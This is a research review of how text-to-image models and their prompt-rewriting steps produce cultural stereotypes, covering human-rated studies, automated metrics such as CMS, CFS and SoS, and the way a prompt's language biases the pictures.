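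Two studies put that kind of question to people who know the places. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Nearly half were academics, and a quarter worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each joined two 90-minute discussions with others in the same country group. Between the two discussions, participants suggested subjects, and the researchers used these to write 120 prompts for four image models. Each participant then reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

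For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) held five focus groups with 25 Indians from five regions of the country. Participants proposed their own prompts and watched Stable Diffusion 2.1 produce four pictures for each. They could then ask for follow-up prompts to test whether different wording would fix a problem.

The participants described several kinds of failure:

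| Kind of failure | Subject | What participants saw | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the subject | Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story about a couple | A man dressed like a monarch, and no woman | Qadri and colleagues |
| A dominant culture replaces another | Bangladeshi Language Day | Writing in Hindi instead of Bengali | Qadri and colleagues |
| A familiar trope stands for the whole | People spending their day in Peshawar | A dusty street with a few rickshaws | Qadri and colleagues |
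| Exoticism: exaggerating some features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate ones | Indian people in Western attire | Women overwhelmingly in saris | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Cultural misappropriation: putting a detail in the wrong cultural setting | Indian breakfast | Foods from different regions on one plate | Ghosh and colleagues |

The systems replaced the named culture with a more dominant one at several levels. Some pictures of people eating street food in Lahore still showed white people. The prompt "South Asian family" produced clothes that Pakistanis and Bangladeshis considered Indian. Within India, "Indian cultural dancers" produced upper-caste forms such as Bharatanatyam and left out the folk dances of more marginalised castes. Naming a region or country can thus replace a Western default with the culture of that place's most powerful group, as when "person from Oceania"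 produced people who looked Australian.

Participants recognised the history behind the tropes. One Indian participant compared the pictures to tourists' photos, which fits the idea that outsiders wrote many of the captions. A Pakistani participant said the vague, dark figures in some pictures resembled colonial photography, from a time when photographers set their lighting and film processing for white skin. Others objected that the pictures seemed decades old and left out modern shopping districts.

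In the pictures of middle-class Indian families, many of the men wore Western clothes but none of the women did. The participants tried several other wordings to get rid of the saris, but none worked. Bianchi and colleagues had the same trouble correcting pictures of African houses, but the participants here knew what an ordinary Indian family looks like.

Participants noticed different problems depending on their background. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained that supposedly South Asian pictures looked Indian, a point the Indian groups raised less forcefully. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, pointed out that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but never a celebration. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the picture followed upper-caste customs. Participants from other castes did not describe these problems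 in the same depth.

Both studies were small and used image models that are now old. Qadri and colleagues chose which pictures to show and required participants to speak English. They think their sample may lean toward the urban upper class. Such studies can find kinds of failure that a ready-made list would miss, but they cannot measure how common those failures are. The focus on India is another limitation. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) warns that using India to represent the whole Global South risks erasing other populations.

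### Stated and unstated expectations

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to hundreds of people in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The paper distinguishes expectations stated in the prompt from those that come from knowing the culture. For example, a prompt for a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding mentions the couple but not a priest or a sacred fire, which someone who knows Hindu weddings will also expect.

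The prompts came from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website about the customs of Australia's migrant communities. The researchers selected passages on family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates, and had GPT-4o turn them into short everyday scenes, such as "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Two language models screened the results, then three people from the country depicted voted on whether each scene was realistic and fitted their values. This left 983 prompts.

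GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 each drew one picture per prompt. Imagen 3 refused 290 of the prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children, which left 3,637 pictures. Three people who were born in the country and had spent most of their childhood there scored each picture 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it fitted the prompt. For any score below 1, they marked whether the problem was with something stated in the prompt, something unstated or both.

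Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. The paper reports that 68% of those ratings involved stated expectations and 49% involved unstated ones; some involved both. The last column below gives both percentages as shares of all ratings.

| Problem marked by the rater | Share of imperfect ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stated expectation only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Unstated expectation only | 31.2% | 14% |
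| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

Raters reported a problem with something the prompt stated in about 30% of all ratings, and with something it left unstated in about 22%. The models often got the named thing wrong. When asked for families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, a model drew *baozi*, which are filled buns. It also left out the doll when asked for Polish children floating a Marzanna doll down a river to mark the end of winter.

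Some of the stated failures have little to do with culture. For example, Canadian raters complained that there was hardly a queue outside a mall on Boxing Day, but this was because the model had not followed the prompt. All the prompts concerned particular countries, so the study cannot separate such general failures from cultural ones, and the 44% figure probably overstates the cultural problem.

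In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned stated details. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly objected to unstated ones, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes or setting, and reported stereotypes more often than raters elsewhere.

GPT-Image's pictures matched the prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.66) and FLUX.1 (0.63). Raters saw a stereotype in 10–16% of each model's pictures. FLUX.1 had the lowest rate, even though its pictures matched the prompts worst. In six of the ten countries, raters considered the two commercial models, GPT-Image and Imagen 3, more stereotypical than the other two. Imagen 3's automatic prompt rewriting was switched on, which may account for some of its stereotypes.

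Those percentages are hard to interpret because each rater saw only one picture per model and prompt, and one picture is rarely enough to reveal a stereotype. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. OpenAI and Google have also released newer image models since the study.

### How well automatic scores match people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use software to score pictures. Nayak and colleagues compared several of these automated scores with their human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the pictures. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

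The best results for how well a picture fitted its prompt were 0.31 for UnifiedReward, a reward model, and 0.30 for VIEScore, which used GPT-4o to grade the picture and explain the grade. CLIPScore, based on the cosine similarity between prompt and picture, did consistently worse. A method that turns the prompt into questions about the picture also scored lower, perhaps because its questions cover only what is in the prompt.

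The raters did not agree closely with one another either, with a correlation of 0.38. The best software came fairly close to that, but the gap was much wider on image quality. The software also gave different reasons for its scores than the raters did. When four language models compared VIEScore's explanations with the raters' comments, the average match was only 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the raters' instructions raised its average match to 2.37 and its correlation to 0.32.

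Human raters sometimes noticed the same error but disagreed about how serious it was. Two Chinese raters both noted that a picture of a Laba Festival feast showed the wrong porridge, but one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5. Averaging the scores can hide such disagreement, though the written comments preserve it. Software that predicts the average score may therefore be useful for ranking models but unreliable for identifying what is wrong with a picture.

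### Does a recognisable picture need markers?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that a picture of "a Mexican person" needs some visible sign of Mexico. Without one, the person could be from a dozen other countries, and the word "Mexican" would have had no effect. On this view, a sombrero is a crude but reasonable response to a vague request.

The ratings in *CulturalFrames* lend this some support, as people evidently do want to recognise their country in the pictures. "Iranian", "Brazilian", "Chinese" and "Japanese" were among the prompt words that raters most often marked as wrongly depicted, partly because the pictures lacked anything specific to the country. Raters in Europe and South America often struggled to find such details. One Brazilian complained that nothing in a picture of a Good Friday meal indicated a Brazilian family.

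But they want a wider choice of markers than the models usually provide. The Pakistani participant who disliked the dusty street in Peshawar listed markets, frescoes, old buildings and woodwork from before independence as alternatives. All of these would have made the city easier to recognise. The street with rickshaws was a stereotype and also a poor marker, since it could have been in many South Asian cities.

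One test that can help separate recognition from stereotype is to repeat the same prompt many times and see how much the pictures vary. Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues objected to headscarves appearing in every picture of Muslim women, but not to headscarves in pictures of Eid, a Muslim festival.

Nayak and colleagues tried a small version of this test. They had FLUX.1 draw four pictures for each prompt, and the effective number of distinct pictures averaged only 1.5. Raters had already found a cultural fault in 20 prompts from India, Poland and China. For every one of these, at least three of the four new pictures repeated the fault. These prompts were not a random sample, but they show that the faults were seldom one-offs.

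Pictures of any subject can lack variety, so the test needs a comparison. If the clothes vary in 50 pictures of American office workers but not in 50 pictures of Indian office workers, a general lack of variety cannot explain the difference. Similarly, Jha and colleagues found that changing the adjective altered pictures of the Swiss more than pictures of Bangladeshis.

The other test is suitability, which means keeping the country the same and changing the scene to see whether a marker such as the sari appears where it does not belong. Lyu and colleagues cite Alsudais (2026), where adding a nationality to prompts for everyday activities led to images of traditional dress. Everyday activities work well for this test because they seldom call for special clothing.

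Prompts that rule out a cultural marker make the test stricter. With "Indian people in Western attire", the model has to show India through something other than clothes, such as faces, streets or shop signs. If saris still appear, they can't be justified as a way to make the image recognisably Indian. Likewise, an image of the African man and his mansion doesn't need a hut, since the man identifies the continent well enough.

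Neither test is enough on its own. A set of Hindu wedding pictures that all show a sacred fire would fail the variety test, even though the fire belongs there. Varied pictures can also be wrong for the scene. *Back to the Communities* notes that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers because it applied diversity regardless of context.

Some newer work scores exaggeration separately from error. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) describes one such method, from *Culture in Action* by Malakouti and colleagues, which tests pictures of social activities from different cultures. The method compares the pictures with written descriptions of cultural details and assesses alignment, hallucination and exaggeration. The distinction is useful because a picture of a family dinner could have the right food, table and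 clothes and still look like a festival.

Suitability also depends on who is judging. In Chile, raters aged 18 to 24 gave the *CulturalFrames* pictures an average of 0.77 for fitting the prompt, while those aged 45 and over gave 0.45. Only 35 Chileans took part, so a few strict raters could account for much of that gap. Across all ten countries, the same age groups differed less, averaging 0.75 and 0.68. Even so, younger and older panels could disagree about which pictures of their country are stereotypes.

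## Stereotypes added by automatic prompt rewriting

In January 2025, researchers asked DALL-E 3, in Arabic, for "a person doing sports in Egypt". The system first rewrote the request as an English description of a runner beside the Nile in Cairo, with pyramids in the background. An image model that follows this description has to draw pyramids, regardless of what it learned about Egypt in training. Urman and colleagues examined thousands of such rewritten prompts to find out how much stereotyping comes from the rewriting.

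### Why systems rewrite prompts

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on long, detailed captions written by another model, but people usually type a few words. *Sora* (2024), a review of large vision models, explains that OpenAI solved this mismatch by having a language model expand short requests into text like the training captions.

The language model has to invent details to make a short request longer. In the study by Urman and colleagues, Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a man in a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress, embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3 expanded "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other backgrounds. So developers can also use rewriting to add diversity, as *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) proposes.

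Control over prompt rewriting varies. Early users of DALL-E 3 could tell ChatGPT to "exactly repeat the same prompt", according to *DEsignBench* (2023). Rewriting is on by default for Imagen 4, but developers can turn it off, according to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Urman and colleagues also wanted to test xAI's system, but the company stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026.

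### The WORLDVIEW prompts

Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short descriptions of everyday people and situations, such as "a lawyer" and "a party". Each description appears once in English with no place named and once for each of 31 pairings of language and place, which makes 8,960 prompts. Several places appear with more than one language, so the pairings cover 25 places. Thirteen of those are in Europe. Cameroon is the only one in sub-Saharan Africa, and Mexico is the only one in Latin America.

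The team sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and analysed one rewritten prompt and one picture for each. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 translated every prompt into English as they rewrote it. GPT-Image-1.5 kept some prompts in the original language, and the team translated those with software.

DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts for mainland China and 50% of those for Russia, compared with under 17% for the English-speaking places. A refused prompt has no rewritten version, so the DALL-E 3 results for China and Russia contain few political scenes.

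### How far a place moves the text

The first score, Contextual Markedness (CMS), compares the rewritten prompt for a place with the rewritten version of the same English prompt without one. It uses the embeddings of the two texts:

CMS = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt with a place, rewritten prompt without a place)

The more the place changes the text, the higher the score. As a made-up example, suppose the rewritten version of "a lawyer" has the embedding (2, 2, 1).

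| Rewritten prompt | Embedding | Cosine similarity | CMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer in the United States | (2, 3, 6) | (4 + 6 + 6) / (3 × 7) = 0.76 | 0.24 |
| A lawyer in Finland | (6, −2, 3) | (12 − 4 + 3) / (3 × 7) = 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the real data, the United States had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21–0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24–0.35) and then Germany. Most other European and East Asian places scored in the middle. Finland with Finnish scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. The three systems ranked the places similarly but not identically, with rank correlations of 0.57–0.67.

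Translation could explain some of this, because the American prompts were in English, like the baseline, while the Finnish ones were not. But Germany scored lower than Australia and India, even though the prompts for those two countries were also in English, so translation can't explain the whole order. The length of the rewritten prompts made almost no difference.

A high score also doesn't prove that the rewriting added a stereotype. The rewritten prompt for Finland will usually mention Finland, and that alone may move its embedding away from the baseline. Accurate local detail would move it further. The team had to look at the words in the rewritten prompts to find out what the systems had added.

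### How widely the same words spread

The second score, Cultural Flattening (CFS), is high when a system adds the same few words to prompts on unrelated subjects. It relies on TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives a word a high value if it is common in one set of texts and rare in the others. The team counted a word as distinctive of a place if its value was above the 75th percentile. They first removed the names of countries, cities and landmarks, since "Cairo" in a prompt about Egypt reveals little about how the system portrays the country.

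CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the vocabulary for a place that is distinctive. Spread is the share of its prompts that contain any of its ten most distinctive words. Take two invented countries with 100 rewritten prompts each, written with 500 different words:

| | Distinctive words | Prevalence | Prompts with a top-ten word | Spread | CFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 of 500 | 0.18 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
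| Country B | 150 of 500 | 0.30 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Country A has fewer words of its own than Country B, but nearly every prompt for Country A contains at least one of them. Country B's words appear only where they are relevant.

The Swiss and Nordic results resemble those for Country A. Finland scored 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5 when the prompt was in Swedish, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system, whether the prompt was in German, French or Italian. Only 15–22% of the vocabulary for these places was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Changing the cut-off or the number of top words hardly affected the ranking.

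### The words the systems added

The table shows the five most distinctive words for some of the places, in order. For Finland it uses the version with Finnish prompts, and for Switzerland the version with German prompts.

| Place | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque |
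| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos |
| Finland | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley | alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid |

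A galabeya is a loose robe, koshary is a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and a felucca is a sailing boat. *Papel picado* is cut-paper bunting, and talavera is glazed pottery.

Urman and colleagues found winter imagery in Finnish prompts about advertising, politics and family life. GPT-Image-1.5 gave its Finnish lawyer a dark suit, which is appropriate for a lawyer, but also added snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif. In one DALL-E 3 example, an Australian opposition politician stands in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala nearby.

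The researchers concluded that the same stereotypes recur in all three systems. Their word lists support this better for Finland and Switzerland than for Mexico. "Sombrero" and "mariachi" are among the top ten words for Mexico with DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not with GPT-Image-1.5, which leaned toward crafts and murals. The method also introduced some errors. "Opus" ranks high for Australia, almost certainly because software reduced "opera" to its Latin singular, and the Finnish list for GPT-Image-1.5 includes "henkil", a fragment of the Finnish word for a person.

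The team decided which words were stereotypical by reading the lists and comparing them with stereotypes known from earlier research. They did not ask panels of people from each place to judge the words, whereas Nayak and colleagues used such panels for pictures.

### Why European countries scored so high

Switzerland and Finland were not among the least flattened places, so rewriting did not simply favour the West. Australia also had a few words that appeared with almost every subject, while the distinctive words for China, Ukraine and Romania appeared mostly with relevant subjects. Some Arabic-speaking places had high markedness but only moderate flattening.

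The choice of places may partly explain this, since over half are European. What each country is known for may also matter. Snow and mountains fit behind almost any scene, while a dish or a festival costume fits only some, so a country with famous scenery can get a high spread score more easily than one with famous food.

The score also does not measure what the words imply. Few viewers would think less of the Swiss after seeing the cliché of a chalet behind an office worker, but adding pyramids and pharaonic motifs to scenes of modern Egyptian life suggests that Egypt has not changed since antiquity.

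In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview draw people of 206 nationalities cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, and disproportionately in those of people from the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. This is a more familiar regional pattern, but WORLDVIEW omits most sub-Saharan African countries, so we can't tell where they would fall in its ranking.

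### From the rewritten text to the picture

To check whether the rewritten text affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues had a visual question answering (VQA) model describe every picture, then applied the same scores to the descriptions. More marked prompts tended to produce more marked pictures, with correlations of 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.50 for Imagen 4. On average, between a third and just under half of the 20 most distinctive words in the descriptions were also among the 20 most distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

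Alsudais had already found a similar link in DALL-E 3. The word "traditional" was in the rewritten prompts of 50.3% of the pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others. Urman and colleagues call rewriting a previously undocumented source of stereotyping, but only their evidence of causation is new. A correlation can't show that rewriting is the cause, because an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even if the prompt didn't mention them.

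They therefore turned to two downloadable models that generate images directly from the text they receive: FLUX.2 Dev and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of a Stable Diffusion model. Each model generated two pictures per prompt with the same settings, one from the original wording and one from the version written for GPT-Image-1.5. The image model's own stereotypes should affect both pictures, so a consistent difference between them comes from the rewriting. The main test covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, with all prompts in English, because the language of a prompt can itself change a picture.

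The markedness figures below are medians, from the original to the rewritten prompts. The last two columns show the change in flattening.

| Place | Markedness, FLUX.2 | Markedness, SDXL | Flattening, FLUX.2 | Flattening, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.583 → 0.660 | 0.691 → 0.707 | +9.2% | +22.5% |
| India | 0.692 → 0.743 | 0.775 → 0.780 | +2.0% | +3.6% |
| United Kingdom | 0.588 → 0.698 | 0.647 → 0.708 | +51.5% | +33.7% |
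| United States | 0.529 → 0.627 | 0.601 → 0.647 | +1.2% | +6.6% |

Markedness rose in all eight comparisons, and every rise was statistically significant except the one for India in SDXL. Mean flattening rose from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2 and from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL. These figures are not comparable with those for the rewritten text, because here the team summed prevalence and spread instead of averaging them. The team did not test the flattening results for significance because there were only four places.

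The rise in markedness is weaker evidence of added stereotypes than it looks, because any extra detail, including a porch or an autumn tree, can move a description away from the baseline. In FLUX.2, the typical rise for a single prompt was largest for the United States (0.084), although rewriting hardly flattened the American pictures.

Counts of individual words are more convincing. Descriptions of the British FLUX.2 pictures mentioned a Union Jack about 12% of the time with the original prompts and about 40% with the rewritten ones. For Australia, "desert" went from none of the descriptions to 14.3%. In SDXL, "decker" (from "double-decker bus") rose from 1.1% to 12.8% for Britain. These words were not in the original prompts, and each comparison used the same image model. Rewriting therefore made the stereotypes much more common, though most of the British pictures still had no flag.

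### India and Switzerland

India was a partial exception because the image models already produced stereotypes from the original prompts, including bindis, dhotis (a wrapped garment for men) and curry. Rewriting added marigolds, *rangoli* floor patterns and the Taj Mahal. In SDXL, it also reduced mentions of unpaved ground from 6.7% of the Indian descriptions to none, and of doorways from 19.7% to 5.9%. Rewriting may therefore have replaced some signs of poverty with signs of festivity. Britain's original pictures also included clichés, such as kilts and Gothic cathedrals.

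The places with the most flattened text were missing from this test, so the researchers added a smaller test for Switzerland. They compared pictures from three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian, an English version with "in Switzerland" added, and a rewritten form of that English version. Comparing the two English versions isolates the effect of rewriting, which added fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen belong more to Bavaria and Austria than to Switzerland. Comparing the translation with the English version before rewriting isolates the effect of language. The words that differed, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", had little to do with culture. The researchers did not remove pictures where the models had failed to interpret the translated prompt, which may exaggerate the language effect.

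The VQA model could be biased or miss details that a person from the country would notice. Using it on both sets of pictures should cancel out much of this error, unless the error differs between the sets. The researchers also checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details, but the check was informal and used pictures from the commercial systems.

One small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, produced all the rewritten text in the causal tests, and the team chose it partly for its price. The commercial systems in the wider audit came from only two companies, OpenAI and Google. The tests show that rewriting can cause stereotypes, but how much it does so in DALL-E 3 or Imagen 4 is unknown, because nobody outside the companies could run those image models on exactly the original text and compare. Google's option to turn off rewriting in Imagen 4 would have allowed something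 close to this comparison, but Urman and colleagues did not use it.

### Rewriting without visible text

A system can have a similar step without producing a rewritten prompt. In many newer downloadable models, the text encoder is a language model with a built-in instruction, called a system prompt, on how to interpret the request. The encoder passes its result to the image model as embeddings, so there is no new text to inspect.

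In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested how this instruction affects neutral prompts such as "a botanist". Removing it weakened the embeddings' associations with gender. They also used the language model to turn the embeddings back into words, and often found gendered terms that the user had not written. The demographic details in those words matched the ones in the picture 64% of the time, which is hard to judge without knowing how often they would match by chance.

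Park and colleagues also found that four models with this kind of encoder drew people from a narrower range of groups than four models without it. The models differed in many other ways, so the test that removed the instruction provides better evidence. The study measured gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, not culture, but a cultural assumption could enter in the same way.

Longer prompts may produce less varied pictures even when the added details are not stereotypes. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compared long prompts with shortened versions that kept only the first sentence or the first three sentences. In every model tested, six pictures from a long prompt varied less than six from a short one, because each added detail rules out other pictures. A rewriting step could offset this by writing a new version of the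 prompt for each picture. In an example from Google, a request for a raccoon in formal clothes was rewritten in two versions, but both specified a white shirt and a bow tie.

### Newer systems

The companies have since retired the audited systems or scheduled them for retirement. OpenAI removed DALL-E 3 from its developer service on May 12, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and later scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 for removal on December 1. Google announced in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that all Imagen models would shut down as early as August 17.

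The scores for these systems may not apply to their replacements, which can use different language models to rewrite prompts. OpenAI still revises prompts for its newer image models and returns the revised text, so researchers can repeat the audit.

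## How the language of a prompt changes the picture

A user might ask in Finnish for a picture of "a German person". The meaning of the prompt points to Germany, but its surface form, the language and script it is written in, points to Finland. In many image models the surface form also affects the picture, so the Finnish prompt produces a different kind of picture from its English translation. Finnish prompts often produce snowy forests, for example. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, measured how strongly each signal shapes the picture. They note that only about 20% of the world's people speak English fluently, so many users are likely to write in another language.

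The user's language can only have this effect if the image model receives the prompt in that language. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 translate every prompt into English first, but Urman and colleagues found that 52.6% of GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten prompts were in other languages. Most evidence on prompt language therefore comes from downloadable models, where researchers know exactly what text the model receives.

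### Translating a word or a whole prompt

An earlier study tested one cultural signal at a time. Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, built a dataset called CulText2I from 200 concepts, such as food, city, god and wedding, in ten languages. For food and Russian, the prompts were:

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| English reference | "a photo of food" |
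| Whole prompt translated | "фото еда" |
| Only the concept translated | "a photo of еда" |
| English with a nationality | "a photo of Russian food" |

A fifth kind added a meaningless string of foreign letters to an English prompt. Six models generated four pictures for each prompt they received, although some received only part of the set.

The researchers then used two methods to measure national association, which is how clearly the pictures point to a country where people speak the prompt's language. The first compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo with Spanish style", one for each nationality. A softmax function converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the nationality with the largest share is the answer. For the second, they asked a VQA model, BLIP-2, for each picture's country of origin and took the majority answer for each set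 of four pictures. A score of 0.5 means that the majority answer was right for half the sets.

The table gives the second measure for translated prompts in three of the models.

| Prompt language | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Llama 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
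| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Hebrew | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| English | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

None of these prompts named a country, so if a picture looked Russian, the Russian words must have caused it. English scored lowest on average across the six models. Ventura and colleagues suggest that English captions are so common, and come from so many places, that English words don't produce a distinct national look. They also suspect that American culture is too widespread for viewers to recognize as American.

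The researchers attribute much of the difference between models to how the text encoder learned its languages. Stable Diffusion's encoder and Llama 2 learned languages other than English only from whatever non-English text their training data contained. The developers of AltDiffusion's encoder trained it to give words with the same meaning similar embeddings in every language. That should weaken the effect of the prompt's language, because the Hindi word for "wedding", for example, ends up close to the English one.

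The CLIP-based measure supports this explanation. It matched Stable Diffusion's pictures to the right nationality for all ten languages, both with translated prompts and with English prompts that named the nationality. For AltDiffusion's pictures, the match rate was 50% with one kind of prompt and 80% with the other. The paper gives the higher figure for translated prompts but also says that naming the nationality worked better, so the two figures are probably swapped. When CLIP matched AltDiffusion's pictures from translated prompts to the wrong nationality, it was always American or German.

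But the table fits the explanation less well. Llama 2 had no special training to align languages, yet its average is barely above AltDiffusion's. The researchers classify DeepFloyd's T5 encoder with AltDiffusion's, but on the five languages DeepFloyd can process, it averaged 0.38, between AltDiffusion's 0.30 and Stable Diffusion 2.1's 0.45. The models also differ in their training pictures, so the encoder is probably only part of the cause.

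The scores also depend on which model judges the pictures. On a smaller set of pictures that people also reviewed, GPT-4 Vision named the right culture 69% of the time and BLIP-2 45%. Both ranked Stable Diffusion first, DALL-E 2 second and AltDiffusion third, so the order of the models is more reliable than the numbers. Translating more of a prompt into a foreign language also made the picture match the concept less well.

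### Two cultures in one prompt

Holtermann and colleagues put the two signals into conflict. They took 171 identities, mostly nationalities, from SeeGULL, the collection of stereotypes that *ViSAGe* also used. For each identity they wrote nine short English prompts by combining three wordings with the words "person", "woman" and "man". Native speakers checked and corrected translations into 13 other languages. Each of seven models generated one picture per prompt, for a total of about 150,000 pictures.

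To score a picture, the researchers compare its embedding with two averages. One is the average embedding of all pictures of the named culture, such as Germans, whatever the language of the prompt. The other is the average for all pictures from prompts in the same language, such as Finnish, whatever identity the prompt named. Both averages pool the pictures from all seven models. The Surface-over-Semantics (SoS) score is the difference:

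SoS = cos(picture, average for the named culture) − cos(picture, average for the prompt language)

A positive score means the picture is closer to the meaning of the prompt, and a negative score means it is closer to the surface form. As an example with invented figures, suppose the average German has the embedding (4, 3, 0) and the average picture from a Finnish prompt has (0, 3, 4). Two models draw "a German person" from the Finnish prompt:

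| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to German average | Similarity to Finnish-prompt average | SoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a snowy forest | (3, 0, 4) | 12 / 25 = 0.48 | 16 / 25 = 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Person in a Berlin street | (3, 4, 0) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 | +0.48 |

The method compares pictures only with other pictures. CLIPScore also needs a caption, so it depends on how well CLIP handles the text. Early drafts of the picture that look like noise have no sensible caption, but researchers can still average their embeddings.

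### Which models follow the language

Only AltDiffusion leaned toward meaning, with an average score of 0.05. Kandinsky 3, a Russian and English model, was almost neutral at −0.007. Its predecessor, Kandinsky 2.1, scored −0.043, and Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest average, −0.048. Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also had negative averages. A multilingual encoder is evidently not enough by itself to make a model lean toward meaning, because Kandinsky 2.1 uses one from the same family as AltDiffusion's.

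These averages hide large differences between languages. AltDiffusion followed the prompt's language more than its meaning for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not trained it on. FLUX.1's scores for Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese were strongly negative and varied little with the identity in the prompt. The identity "Japanese" was an exception, as it tended to show up more strongly than others in most models' images.

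The paper's main result is that every model except AltDiffusion had a strong surface tendency in two to six languages. "Strong" means that the median score is in the lowest quarter of all 98 combinations of model and language, so about 25 combinations had to qualify, however weak the effect was. The more informative finding is that AltDiffusion accounted for at most one of them.

A shared script only partly explains which languages produce similar patterns of scores. The researchers correlated the scores for each pair of languages across models and identities. Italian and Spanish had a correlation of 0.7, as did English and German, which is consistent with Latin-script languages behaving alike. But Chinese also correlated at 0.7 with Korean, which uses a different script, and at only 0.3 with Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

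The patterns also appeared in pictures of houses. With prompts in seven languages for the house that a person of each identity lives in, the scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those for people. The team also repeated the main analysis with DINO, an image encoder that learned from pictures without captions, and found similar patterns, so the results don't depend on CLIP's associations between words and pictures.

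### Following the effect through the text encoder

A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the image model normally receives only the final output. Holtermann and colleagues used a technique called Diffusion Lens to give the image model the intermediate output after every fourth layer instead. They did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, in all the languages except English, with four different starting noises.

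Scores were only slightly below zero in early layers, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and became more negative in later layers. In Kandinsky 3, scores for European languages moved back toward neutral from layer 20 onward, while those for most Asian languages moved further toward surface form. The researchers attribute this to encoders relying on superficial clues when they have had too little exposure to a language, and to later layers amplifying those clues.

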